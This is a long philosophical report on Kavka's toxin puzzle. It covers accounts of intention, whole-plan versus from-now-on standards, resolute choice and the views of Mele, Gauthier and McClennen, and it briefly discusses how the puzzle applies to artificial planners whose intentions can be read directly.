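# The toxin puzzle for agents whose intentions can be read directly

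## Kavka's offer and the ideas needed to discuss it

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action and the theory of rational choice. In it, a person can gain a fortune by intending to do something but gains nothing by doing it. Gregory Kavka set out the case in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a four-page article in the journal *Analysis*. Philosophers still disagree about whether a clear-headed person could win the prize and what the winner should do next.

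### The offer

In Kavka's story, an eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm, as your spouse, a biochemist, confirms. The billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. If you meet this condition, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, hours before the time for drinking, and you will know whether it is there. You are then free to change your mind, not drink the toxin, and keep the money. Your daughter, a lawyer, has checked the documents and confirms these terms.

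A machine designed by "the great Doctor X", consisting of a brain scanner and computer, determines whether you have the intention. Kavka makes you a cognitive scientist, a materialist and a loyal former student of Doctor X, so you have no doubt that the machine will get it right. You therefore know that you can't bluff by telling the billionaire you intend to drink, because only the machine's reading counts.

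At first it seems you can get the million dollars without drinking the toxin, by intending tonight to drink it and declining tomorrow. Then you notice that anyone who still plans at midnight to decline does not intend to drink. Perhaps you should actually drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But by the afternoon the bank transfer will have gone through or not, and drinking cannot affect it. So you return to the idea of intending now and changing your mind later, which Kavka points out is at most intending to intend. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and mutter "I will drink that toxin" over and over.

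Kavka ends the story without saying whether you get paid. He thinks you cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty, because you have no reason to drink. According to a later paper, *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely agree that ordinary rational agents could not form the intention in the normal way, just by deciding, and the most prominent dissenters are David Gauthier and Edward McClennen.

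### What the contract rules out

Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests binding yourself to drink. You could promise to drink, choosing someone who would never release you from the promise. You could sign an agreement that gives everything you own, including the million, to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink. You could even hire a hitman to kill you if you don't swallow the toxin. Your daughter then points out that the contract forbids outside incentives like these. Without that rule there would be no puzzle, because any of them would give you an ordinary reason to drink. Losing everything you own, for example, is worse than a day in bed, so you would intend to drink in the way that people intend to go to the dentist.

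The contract also forbids hiring a hypnotist. Hypnosis might well produce the state that the scanner detects, but it would bypass your judgement, and the puzzle is about which intentions a person can form by thinking about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats such gimmicks as ways of making oneself irrational for good reasons. Its main example is Derek Parfit's story of a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational so that a robber's threats can no longer influence him.

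Forgetting the main facts is also ruled out, for a different reason. Someone who forgot that the money comes before the drinking, and believed that only drinkers get paid, would think he had an excellent reason to drink, but he would in effect be responding to another offer.

Kavka's stipulations about you and your circumstances rule out a few more ways around the puzzle. Promising yourself that you will drink would help if you never released yourself from such promises, but you sometimes do. Your nephew, a private investigator, finds that you are the first person to receive the offer, so you have no evidence that earlier recipients won only when they went on to drink. Such a link between winning and drinking would be the kind of correlation found in Newcomb's Problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor has already filled a box, or left it empty, according to a forecast of your choice.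 In a variant that Kavka adds in passing, the nephew finds that past winners drank less often than past losers.

*Dynamic Choice* mentions one more way to form the intention, which would be hard to police. A person with a superstitious dread of being jinxed for taking the money and not drinking the toxin might form the intention quite easily. But nobody can consciously plan to rely on that dread. You still know all the facts, trust the scanner, and have only your own decision to work with.

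### The outcomes in figures

Let M be the prize and c the harm of drinking, both measured in dollars. Kavka sets M at $1,000,000 but gives no dollar value for the illness. Suppose c is $10,000. The exact figure does not matter as long as M is much larger than c.

| | Drink in the afternoon | Do not drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Intend at midnight** | M − c = $990,000 | M = $1,000,000 |
| **Do not intend at midnight** | −c = −$10,000 | $0 |

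Intending to drink makes you $1,000,000 better off whether or not you then drink, and drinking makes you $10,000 worse off whatever you intended. If you could choose the intention and the action independently, you would intend to drink, then not drink, and collect the full million.

But you cannot set them independently. Aiming for the full million means planning, at midnight, not to drink. A person with that plan does not intend to drink, so the scanner detects no such intention and the payment is $0. The contract does allow someone who sincerely intended at midnight to drink, then changed their mind over breakfast, to keep the full million, but Kavka denies that anyone can plan this.

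Once "intend, then do not drink" is ruled out as a plan, the choice is between $990,000 and $0, and hardly anyone would hesitate. Kavka stresses that you would willingly put up with the illness to earn the million, so fear of the toxin is not the obstacle. The dispute is about whether the $990,000 is really available to someone who can see at midnight that, by the afternoon, drinking will bring in nothing and cause an illness valued at $10,000.

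*Dynamic Choice* calls situations like this autonomous benefit cases, in which one benefits from forming an intention but not from acting on it. Kavka had come across the same structure in nuclear strategy, where *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a nation that can prevent an attack only by really intending to retaliate, although it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if the attack came. The toxin puzzle emerged from a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge about that article. It replaces mass killing with a stomach ache. It also makes the intention unconditional, because the time to drink the toxin always comes, whereas a nation that successfully deters an attack never has to decide whether to retaliate.

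### What an intention is

Doctor X's machine is supposed to detect intentions. The most useful account of intentions for this report comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who characterises them by their roles in a person's thinking and conduct. His example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) is an intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Given this intention, he has to work out how to get to the airport. The intention also combines with his other plans to rule out some options. He can't take the afternoon limousine, for instance, because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. If he settles on a cab at 6 p.m., he will normally set about taking one when he sees that it is 6 p.m. By default, he also treats the decision to fly on Sunday as settled, though he could reconsider it if circumstances changed. Bratman thinks people need such states because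 deliberation takes time, and because they have to coordinate with other people and with themselves at later times.

In this report, an *intention* is a settled plan to act that normally controls later conduct, guides further planning and resists being reopened. A person who intended at midnight to drink the toxin would regard the question of whether to drink as closed, cancel tomorrow's dinner and perhaps ask their spouse to stay at home. A real intention can still lapse before the person acts on it. *Reconsideration* is reopening the question of whether to act. *Follow-through* is doing the intended act when its time comes, after the reading has determined whether the agent wins the prize.

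You can wish wholeheartedly that you were going to drink the toxin without intending to drink it, because you may not have settled on doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports a consensus that intending to do something involves wanting to do it, at least in the sense of being motivated. But on Bratman's view, even your strongest desire is not yet an intention, because it need not involve any commitment to act.

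The relation between intention and prediction is more contested. Many philosophers hold that anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it, and Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". But the belief alone is not enough for an intention, since people confidently predict that they will be seasick without intending to be. If you learned that a burglar was going to pour the toxin down your throat tomorrow, you would expect to swallow it, but an accurate scanner would detect no intention to drink it.

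A promise is made to another person and gives them a claim, which they can waive. People sometimes make promises they don't intend to keep. A promise also gives the person who makes it a new reason to act, so promising a friend to drink the toxin would spoil the puzzle. Bratman denies that an intention provides a reason in this way. If it did, making a foolish decision could create enough reason to carry it out.

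Some philosophers deny that an intention is a mental state. Michael Thompson, who draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's work, thinks that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it, even if only slightly. Kavka's story depends on the more common view that an intention is a mental state, which a scanner could find in your head at midnight. Bratman's account fits that view without tying intentions to brains. Anything with states that play these roles, including a computer program, could count as having intentions.

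### Two standards and the theories of choice

Suppose now that the scanner did find the intention. The million is in your account and the afternoon has come. Should you drink?

One way to answer is to use the *whole-plan standard*, which judges an act by whether it belongs to the best course of action over the entire problem. If nobody can plan to intend and then refuse, the best available course is to intend and then drink, which is worth $990,000, so drinking meets the standard. The *from-now-on standard* judges an act only by the consequences still open when one performs it. By this standard, drinking is worth −$10,000 and refusing is worth $0, because the million is yours either way. Bratman and Kavka both view the afternoon this way, as a choice between a few painless hours and a few painful ones.

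The two standards seldom conflict in ordinary life. If the billionaire had offered to pay on the spot for drinking the toxin, both would favour drinking it, because the million would still depend on it. They conflict here because the billionaire pays for the intention, and pays before the act.

Several theories of choice bear on the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces two of them through Ulysses, who wants to sail past the Sirens and get home but knows their song will make him want to stay. *Sophisticated choice* means predicting one's later preferences and adopting only plans one will then carry out. A sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. Kavka's contract forbids binding oneself in this way, so a sophisticated chooser who expects to refuse the toxin does not plan to drink it and does not get the million. *Resolute choice* means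 adopting the plan that is best at the outset and carrying it out even when a fresh choice would favour stopping. McClennen's resolute chooser forms the intention, gets the money and drinks the toxin.

Ulysses is an imperfect analogy for the toxin case because the song changes what he wants, whereas you want the same things in the afternoon as you did at midnight. The only difference is that by then the money no longer depends on anything you do.

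*Policy selection* means choosing the rule from situations to acts that does best overall, then following it in the situation one is in. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on an online forum where people have developed such theories, defines the best policy as the mapping from observations to actions that is best as estimated by the agent's prior beliefs. Policy selection often leads to the same conduct as resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan made earlier, but a policy selector needs no earlier plan and can work out for the first time in the afternoon which rule would have been best, then follow it.

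*Causal decision theory*, or CDT, is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best. In the afternoon the only relevant effect of drinking is illness, so a follower of CDT refuses. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes a rival, a form of policy selection called *functional decision theory*, or FDT. A follower of FDT chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that output, including predictions. The difference between the theories matters in the toxin case if the midnight reading depends on the same procedure that will choose in the afternoon. Whether it does depends on how the scanner works.

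An *intention reader* is any device or person that inspects an agent's inner state, program or plans and reports whether it intends an act. Kavka's story includes one, and he does not explain how it works, but with an artificial agent the mechanism can be explained. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks us to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm with access to its own source code. Anyone else who has that code can inspect it too. Other artificial agents write out their plans in ordinary language, or run on neural networks whose internal numbers researchers can record. The question for AI is what changes when an intention reader inspects a program, a plan or a network instead of a brain.

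## Kavka's brain scanner: why a reasoner who can change its mind seems to fail

Kavka needs only a few sentences to argue that you can't win the prize just by thinking about what to do. Spelled out, his argument has three premises:

1. In the afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a strong reason not to, because it will make you ill.
2. At midnight you know this.
3. You can't intend to do something that you know you will have no reason to do, at least when you also know of a strong reason against it.

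It follows that at midnight you don't intend to drink, so a scanner that makes no mistakes finds no intention to pay for. (Whether such a scanner is even a consistent idea is a separate dispute.)

The claim that you will have no reason to drink depends on the from-now-on standard, which Gauthier and McClennen don't accept as decisive. On Gauthier's view, anyone who had formed the intention to drink would have a reason to do so, because drinking would meet the whole-plan standard. Some philosophers want to revise the theory of rationality along these lines, so that rational people do better in practice. Andreou (2008), in *The Newxin puzzle*, uses a new choice situation to argue that this approach leads to a more radical revision than its supporters have recognised.

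Kavka's story assumes that you know all this at midnight, since the contract forbids you to forget the main facts. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) makes the point an explicit rule, condition C, under which the billionaire pays only if you are convinced, while intending to drink, that you will have no reason to drink. Kavka's contract has no such clause, and Mele adds it to keep the puzzle in its hardest form.

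The remaining premise is Kavka's view that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, meaning things the agent values about the act or its possible consequences. The million dollars is not a consequence of drinking the toxin, so it can't support the intention to drink it. Kavka observes that if an intention were instead a command you gave yourself, you could issue it at midnight, and if it were a decision fully under your control, you could simply decide.

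Kavka draws two conclusions. The first is that intentions are only partly voluntary. He thinks reasons for acting constrain what you can intend, much as evidence constrains what you can believe. The second is that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. We tend to judge an intention both by its effects and by whether the intended act makes sense, and when these judgements conflict, Kavka says, you have to give something up. You might drink the toxin, which would be irrational. You might fail to form an intention that would earn you the money. Or you might become less rational by talking yourself into believing that only drinkers get paid.

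### Impossible to form, irrational to form, irrational to carry out

People who say that the toxin can't be "rationally intended" may mean that nobody could form the intention to drink it, that forming the intention would be irrational, or that drinking would be irrational. Inferring any one of these claims from another requires an extra premise.

Suppose drinking the toxin in the afternoon would be irrational. To conclude that intending to drink it is also irrational, you need the further principle that a rational intention must be an intention to do something rational. Someone who judges intentions by their effects will reject that principle, because intending to drink the toxin earns $1,000,000.

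Suppose instead that forming the intention would be irrational. It doesn't follow that you couldn't form it, because people form irrational intentions every day. In *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend*, Morauta (2010) imagines a woman, Emily, who intends to drink because intending to might win her the prize, although she believes she ought not to drink. Emily is irrational, but an accurate scanner would still detect her intention. Morauta attributes her irrationality to the conflict between her intention and her belief about what she ought to do. He sees nothing irrational in forming an intention for the sake of a prize.

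Fernando Rudy-Hiller, in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (2019), distinguishes metaphysical from rational constraints on intention. A state that violates a metaphysical constraint isn't an intention at all. An intention that violates only a rational constraint can't be formed rationally, but something like hypnosis might still produce it.

The difference disappears for a perfectly rational agent. Such an agent never forms an irrational intention, so it won't form this one if it is irrational. But then the agent "can't" form it only because of what we mean by perfect rationality, and nothing follows about agents who are less than perfectly rational.

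### An agent who could win

Mele tests Kavka's account of intention by imagining a man, Ted, who could win the money. An evil genius is determined that Ted will drink any nonlethal liquid toxin near him. Ted has mistaken toxins for iced tea and has swallowed others while sleepwalking. The genius leaves him alone only when he knows that Ted is going to drink the toxin intentionally. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, which he does only when he has a reason.

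When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted sees that he is going to be ill anyway, so he might as well intend to drink and be paid for it. Tomorrow he will have no reason to drink, because it will gain him nothing, but also no reason to abandon his intention, because that won't spare him the illness. He only has to settle whether he drinks intentionally or by accident, and he has no preference between the two. People sometimes choose between equally good options by tossing a coin, and Mele argues that Ted can choose one because it comes with a million dollars. Ted plans to stir the toxin into a milkshake and goes to bed confident of the money.

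Following through costs an ordinary winner c, or $10,000, but it costs Ted nothing extra because he loses c whatever he does.

Mele concludes that an intention need not rest on a reason for the intended act. He thinks the rest of us fail for a different reason, which is that nobody can intend to do something, at least consciously, while convinced that they won't even try to do it. We know that we will have no reason to drink, and we infer that we won't try when the time comes. Ted isn't convinced of this. On this account, the seemingly generous freedom to change your mind loses you the money, because you can already foresee that you will leave the vial alone in the afternoon.

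The verdicts on forming the intention, keeping it and acting on it differ in Ted's case. Mele thinks it is rational for Ted to form the intention. Once the money has arrived, Ted has no reason to keep the intention and no reason to drop it, so he is stuck with it, and Mele suggests calling his state non-rational. Whether the drinking is irrational depends on what it takes to have a reason. Sam, for example, would win a million dollars by swimming the English Channel but knows he can't swim. If people have reasons only for what they believe they can do, Sam has no reason to swim the Channel and Ted has no reason to avoid the toxin, so Ted's drinking is not irrational. If people can have reasons to do what they know they can't, Ted does have a reason not to drink, and one may call his drinking irrational, though it would be pointless for him to resist.

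Ted's case may seem too unusual to tell us about anyone else, since he is pursued by an evil genius, so Mele offers a more realistic example, which he owes to Kavka. A president is sure that a large nuclear attack would set off retaliation whatever orders the president gave, because surviving generals would ignore any order to hold back. Such a president could intend to retaliate in order to deter an attack, just as Ted intends to drink in order to get the money.

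Ted is a counterexample to Kavka's general claim that intentions always rest on reasons for acting. But Kavka also makes the narrower claim that you can't intend to do what you have no reason to do when you have substantial reasons *not* to do it. If Ted has no reason to avoid a toxin that he can't avoid, his case doesn't refute this narrower claim.

### A missing motive

Rudy-Hiller agrees that Ted could win but thinks Mele draws the wrong lesson from the case. Rudy-Hiller's alternative depends on the difference between a reason that justifies an act and a motive that explains it. A motive can explain why someone committed a terrible crime without justifying the crime. People also intend to do things they consider unjustified, out of weakness of will or a desire to do something bad. So intending to do something doesn't always require expecting to have a reason that justifies it.

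According to Rudy-Hiller, you can't form an intention by deliberating while you believe that you will have no motive that could explain the act. You don't need to have a motive in mind beforehand, as long as you don't believe that there will be none. Ted meets this condition. If someone asks him in the afternoon why he is drinking, he can answer that he decided to and has no reason to change his mind. His intention explains the act, as a desire usually would. An ordinary person would have no answer, and knows this at midnight. Rudy-Hiller takes this to be the deeper explanation, since you are convinced that you won't try to drink because you foresee no motive for drinking.

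A small change to the offer raises a problem for this account. Suppose the billionaire adds five dollars, payable on the spot, for actually drinking the toxin. You now have a motive for drinking, and even a justifying reason, though a very weak one. If you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, you still expect not to drink, and forming the intention seems no easier than before. Mele's rule explains why, since you are still convinced that you won't try. A rule about missing motives explains it only if a five-dollar motive is too weak to explain your drinking. Rudy-Hiller could say that it is, but he would then be asking whether the motive is strong enough to move you, which is very close to asking whether you expect to try. He leaves it open whether someone could intend an act while fully believing that they won't even attempt it.

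On both accounts, someone who knows she is stubborn could form the intention to drink the toxin without difficulty. Rudy-Hiller accepts that people occasionally do things only because they have decided to do them. Someone who knew she was like this could foresee a motive for drinking and would also expect to try.

### Whether the prize is a reason to intend

Kavka assumes that the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink, but some philosophers deny even that. Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah hold that only reasons for doing something can support deliberation about whether to intend it. On their view, the billionaire has given you the wrong kind of reason, much as someone would by paying you to hold a belief.

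Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, illustrates the comparison with two arguments for believing in God. Anselm offered what he took to be evidence that God exists, whereas Pascal pointed to the rewards of believing. Someone convinced by Anselm's argument can believe on the strength of it, but someone convinced by Pascal's has to bring about the belief indirectly, perhaps by taking the Eucharist more often and seeing less of their atheist friends. Pascal's reasons also don't make the belief any more rational as a belief. Likewise, it is hard to form an intention on the strength of the toxin prize, and the prize doesn't seem to make the intention more rational as an intention.

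Morauta calls a reason to intend an act *state-based* if it is not also a reason to perform the act. He reconstructs an argument that there are no such reasons:

- If something is a reason for you to intend an act, you could form the intention for that reason.
- You could never form an intention to act for anything other than a reason to perform that act.
- So only reasons to perform an act are reasons to intend it.

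He thinks everyday cases refute the claim that you could never form an intention for any other reason. Claire can't decide whether to go to the cinema tonight or have dinner with friends, because the options are evenly balanced, and her dithering is keeping her from her work. She decides on the cinema, partly so that she can stop thinking about it. Getting on with her work this afternoon is a reason to settle the question, and she can plainly act on that reason even though it is no reason to see a film tonight.

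Morauta also doubts that you must be able to form an intention for every reason you have. Suppose Will loves surprise parties, and there is one waiting for him next door. That seems to be a reason for him to go, but he can't go for that reason, because if he knew about the party it wouldn't be a surprise. If there can be reasons like this, the prize could be an excellent reason for an intention you can't form, which is roughly what Kavka believes.

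Accepting Claire's reason doesn't commit anyone to accepting the billionaire's. Schroeder defends some state-based reasons, which he calls state-given, but he still counts the toxin prize as the wrong kind. In one example, he is wondering whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. His brother will phone later to say whether he will be there, which is a good reason not to decide yet. But if his wife needs to know now whether she will have the car, he has a good reason to decide at once, although her need for an answer doesn't favour either going or staying. He contrasts these reasons with an offer of $1,000 if, until half an hour before a talk at Oxford, he remains undecided about whether to give it naked. That would be hard to do just for the money. Schroeder explains the difference by saying that intentions serve to close deliberation and coordinate what we do. His wife benefits from his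 decision because she can rely on the question being closed, but the billionaire's money is unrelated to either of these functions.

Brunero (2024), in *The Primacy of the Practical*, calls the debate over such reasons complicated and leaves it unsettled. He argues that, in ordinary cases, we have reasons to intend because we have reasons to act and intending is a means to acting. He compares forming an intention to see an exhibition with buying a ticket for it. On one principle he takes from Bratman, a reason for an end is also a reason for the means it requires, but only if the agent can attain the end. Brunero doesn't apply this principle to the toxin prize. Intending to drink is the only means to the million, so the principle would give you a reason to intend if you can form the intention and none if you can't. That would be odd, because we would have to know whether you can win the prize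 before we could say whether it gives you a reason to try.

Morauta thinks the toxin case is a bad place to start investigating state-based reasons, because it combines a reward for intending with a reason not to act. He prefers a version in which a billionaire pays you a million dollars if, thirty seconds from now, you intend to raise your arm thirty seconds after that. As in the toxin case, the money arrives before the time to act and doesn't depend on what you then do. Morauta is fairly sure that he could form this intention for the sake of the prize, perhaps with a little psychological training, and quite sure that somebody could.

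Raising your arm has practically no downside, whereas drinking the toxin has disutility c. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, treats this contrast as central to the puzzle. She asks why a reward for intending can get us to intend a pointless act but not one that we have reasons against. She rejects explanations based on the kind of reason on offer, the lack of a reason to drink, or the lack of a belief that you will drink.

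Part of the answer may be that an ordinary person who intended to drink the toxin would have a $10,000 reason to reconsider once the prize is settled, and can foresee this at midnight. Someone who intends to raise an arm has no reason to reconsider if nothing counts against raising it, and neither does Ted, who would gain nothing by changing his mind. This explanation fits Mele's diagnosis better than the view that only reasons for acting can support an intention, because neither Ted nor the arm-raiser has a reason for acting.

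### Agents without human psychology

Much of this argument would apply to any agent that has intentions, but some of it depends on what humans are like. An artificial planner might keep a list of plans, which it can add to or delete from, and arrange its other activities around them. An intention reader would inspect that list at midnight.

The planner's psychology doesn't settle whether it will have any reason to drink. If the from-now-on standard is correct, it applies to the planner too, and if Gauthier is right to reject it for people, the planner may also have a reason to drink. The conflict that makes Emily irrational also doesn't seem unique to humans, since any agent that judges it ought not to drink and plans to drink anyway has the same conflict.

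Mele's rule is plausibly general as well. An agent that has settled on drinking the toxin clears its schedule for the day of illness, while one convinced that it won't even try to drink leaves the schedule alone. An agent in both states would have to organise the same day in two incompatible ways. If it kept "drink the toxin" on its list but arranged everything else on the assumption that it wouldn't drink, there would be little reason to call the entry an intention.

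The conviction that you won't try is less universal. You have it because you know how you behave when a day of pain would gain you nothing. Morauta points out that whether everyone in your position would share it is an empirical question, unless the puzzle stipulates that they would. He expects that some people wouldn't, such as the unreflective and those who believe they always do what they intend. A planner's forecast would likewise depend on its design. If it reviews each plan when the time comes and deletes any it no longer has reason to carry out, it can predict at midnight that it will delete this one. It then fails for the same reason you do.

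The difficulty of forming an intention for the sake of a reward may be specific to humans. A planner could have a routine that adds a plan to its list whenever having that plan would earn a reward. Shah and Hieronymi could reply that this isn't deliberation about whether to drink the toxin, and that it resembles hypnosis, except that the planner does it to itself. Kavka's contract rules out hypnosis but doesn't cover whether an agent may edit its own list of plans, because the question doesn't arise for humans.

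A planner that carries out every entry automatically would not be enough either. It would satisfy Mele's rule, because it would expect to drink. But Rudy-Hiller argues that an agent with an intention can still ask, right up to the time of acting, whether the act makes sense, so forming an intention is not like switching on an autopilot. If a mechanism that bypasses this ability fully explains what the agent will do, the agent can predict the act but can't intend it.

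A mechanism may still help an agent keep an intention. Rudy-Hiller describes Myrna, an academic who checked her email every five minutes until she installed a program that blocks it for hours at a time. Now she can form firm intentions to meet her deadlines, and knowing how the program works doesn't weaken them. But Myrna already wanted to meet her deadlines, and the program only removes a distraction. The toxin drinker would need a mechanism that preserved the intention to drink despite a good reason to drop it, while leaving the drinker free to change their mind.

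In a note, Mele considers strong-willed people who have a heroic commitment to honouring their intentions, whatever those are. He thinks they might well be able to intend to drink the toxin, but he excludes them from the prize under condition C, because their commitment would give them a reason to drink and they would know it. Kavka's contract has no such condition.

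## McClennen's test of follow-through: the resolute-choice answer

Under Kavka's contract, someone who intends at midnight to drink the toxin but changes their mind the next morning keeps the million. Edward McClennen changed the offer in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) so that this person gets nothing. In his version, which Bratman quotes, a "brain-mind machine" tests you "to see if you have the capacity to act on such a plan". To win, you need both the intention and this capacity. The other terms stay the same.

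The capacity to carry out the intention must involve more than the ability to swallow, which nearly everyone has. Bratman supposes that you somehow make yourself forget the awkward facts at midnight and so come to intend to drink. In the afternoon you would see that drinking gains you nothing, and you would leave the vial alone. He concludes that you would lack the capacity to carry out your intention, and that you would not get the money if the machine were accurate. So McClennen's machine has to check whether you will act on the intention once the prize is settled, as well as whether you have it.

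McClennen's test removes one of the four outcomes in Kavka's offer, the full $1,000,000 for someone who sincerely intends to drink and then changes their mind. That person fails the test because the machine classifies anyone who would refuse as lacking the capacity to drink. You are still free to refuse in the afternoon, but if you would, you have already lost the money. The remaining outcomes are $990,000 for people who will drink and $0 for people who won't.

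One could read "capacity" more loosely, as something a person can have without using it. A former smoker may be capable of turning down a cigarette and still accept one. If the machine tested only for this kind of capacity, some people would pass and then refuse to drink, and McClennen's offer would hardly differ from Kavka's. On either reading, drinking the toxin earns no money.

### The evening self and the afternoon self

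McClennen treats you this evening and you tomorrow afternoon as two parties with different interests. This evening you want to plan to drink and to be able to do it, since together these are worth $990,000. Tomorrow afternoon you would rather not drink. McClennen calls this a coordination problem and says you gain if you can solve it. A resolute chooser solves it by making the plan in the evening and sticking to it in the afternoon.

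According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter on his theory, McClennen wants a plan that one can defend both when making it and when acting on it. He doesn't think the afternoon self should simply obey the evening self. He argues that coordinating one's choices over time saves scarce resources that one values at both times. In the toxin case, the afternoon self of a resolute person has a million dollars and a vial to drink, while the afternoon self of someone who would refuse has no prize and a painless day. If the afternoon self compares these two situations as wholes, it too has reason to be glad of being resolute.

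This coordination problem is unusual, though, because the afternoon self can avoid an illness valued at $10,000 by backing out after the evening self has done its part. When two friends have agreed to meet for lunch, neither usually gains by going elsewhere once the other is on the way. The two selves are more like people making an exchange in which one has to deliver first.

McClennen also argues that Bratman ought to agree with him. Bratman defends habits of not reconsidering one's plans by their long-run benefits, which include less deliberation and better coordination with other people and with one's own later selves. A habit that wins you a million dollars by coordinating tonight's self with tomorrow's seems justified on the same grounds. Bratman replies that sticking to a plan when you can see that dropping it would be better is a kind of rule-worship, though he is more tolerant of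 it in the design of machines.

### Gauthier's farmers

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with an exchange in which one side delivers first, an example adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's will be ready the week after. Both would do better harvesting together than alone, but the neighbour will help next week only if she expects help in return. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care how his neighbour fares. Once his own crops are in, helping her would be work with no benefit to him. If he judges each act by its consequences from then on, he won't return her help. She knows this, so they each harvest alone.

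A sincere assurance that he will return her help would solve the problem. She is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar, so an insincere assurance wouldn't convince her. But he can't sincerely assure her that he will do something if he knows he will have sufficient reason not to do it.

Gauthier thinks that if the farmer does badly by his own aims because of what he counts as a sufficient reason, the farmer has got his reasons wrong. Gauthier rejects the reply that the farmer does as well as a rational person in his position can, and that other people do better because they care about their word or lie more skilfully. On Gauthier's view, an act is possible for a rational person if she would perform it, or at least might, given sufficient reason, so being rational doesn't restrict what she can do the way a bad back might.

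Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by how well life goes for someone who uses it, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. A farmer whose way of deliberating would lead him to return help can sincerely assure others that he will, which gets his crops in. Likewise, a person whose way of deliberating would lead her to drink the toxin can intend at midnight to drink it. On this view, an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even when another act would have better consequences from that moment on.

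Gauthier imagines an objector who grants that it would be useful to believe that drinking is rational but insists that the belief is false. The objector points out that people can benefit from false beliefs, and sees no reason why this couldn't be one of them. Gauthier rejects the comparison with belief. Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, but he sees no reason to suppose that good consequences from now on are such a standard for acts. He admits that the objector's position is consistent. He claims only that we should prefer an account on which deliberating rationally doesn't defeat the deliberator's own aims, if we can find one.

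Gauthier then turns to the toxin itself. Suppose you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. If the donor accepted this as proof of your intention, and you had no less unpleasant way to convince him, you would surely accept a wretched night and a day's illness for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink, since that gets you the same million without the wretched night.

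The couch proves less than he wants. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) points out, about similar devices, that behaviour a mechanism forces on you isn't an action, so you can have good reason to lock it in even if doing the same thing voluntarily would be irrational. By contrast, someone who drinks at eight o'clock with her hands free has to decide to drink.

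Gauthier returned to the case in *Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle* (1998), where he describes intending and then drinking as "part of the best course of action" that you could embrace as a whole (quoted in Fumagalli, *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions*, 2021). He is applying the whole-plan standard, but only to courses of action that you could plan at midnight.

### Which intentions to carry out

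Gauthier doesn't think a rational person carries out every intention. Suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would be only a minor inconvenience to the other person, Gauthier thinks it is rational to break the promise.

He considers the rule that you should honour an assurance only if you were rational to give it, but this rule excuses people too easily. Say you offer $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50. You should have known this, so your offer wasn't rational, and under the rule you could take the object and not pay. Anyone who knew you thought this way would refuse to deal with you.

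Instead, Gauthier compares honouring the assurance with having given no assurance at all. Paying $100 passes this test if the object is worth that much to you, even though you could have paid less. Keeping the foolish promise fails it. If a commitment passes, you choose the best act compatible with it; otherwise, you choose the best act open to you.

A toxin drinker who has already been paid expects to end up with $990,000 if she drinks, compared with $0 if she had never formed the intention, so she should drink. Suppose instead she learned that morning that the illness would be so much worse than expected that she would pay $1,200,000 to avoid it. Drinking would then leave her $200,000 worse off than if she had ignored the billionaire, so she should refuse and keep the money. As long as the commitment passes this test, she doesn't ask whether refusing would be better than drinking. Gauthier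 thinks she couldn't form the intention while planning to refuse if refusing looked best.

MacIntosh sets out the principles behind this theory as seven conditions, which come to the following:

1. Whether an intention or an act is rational depends on the correct style of deliberation.
2. The aim of rational choice is that one's life go best, so the correct style is the one that makes one's life go best if one follows it.
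3. It is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational.
4. It is never rational to act on an intention if one expects that doing so will leave one's life worse than if one had never had it.
5. So it is never rational to form an intention to do such an act.
6. A rational person need not do, or intend, only those acts that make her life go best.
7. She should deliberate in a more indirect way if that will make her life go better.

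Kavka would accept the requirement that one expect the intended act to be rational, since his own argument relies on something similar. He and Gauthier disagree about indirect deliberation. Kavka thinks that in the afternoon you have to weigh drinking by what it will do for you, and Gauthier thinks you do better in life if you sometimes don't. Gauthier's 1984 theory counted an act as rational whenever forming the intention to do it had been the best choice. In 1994, because of threats that fail, he added a ban on acts that leave you worse off than if you had never intended them. With an accurate reader and a mild toxin, both versions favour drinking.

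### Whether a good plan makes drinking rational

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, agrees with Gauthier that intending to drink the toxin is rational because the intention earns the prize. He denies that this makes drinking it rational, since drinking earns nothing and hurts.

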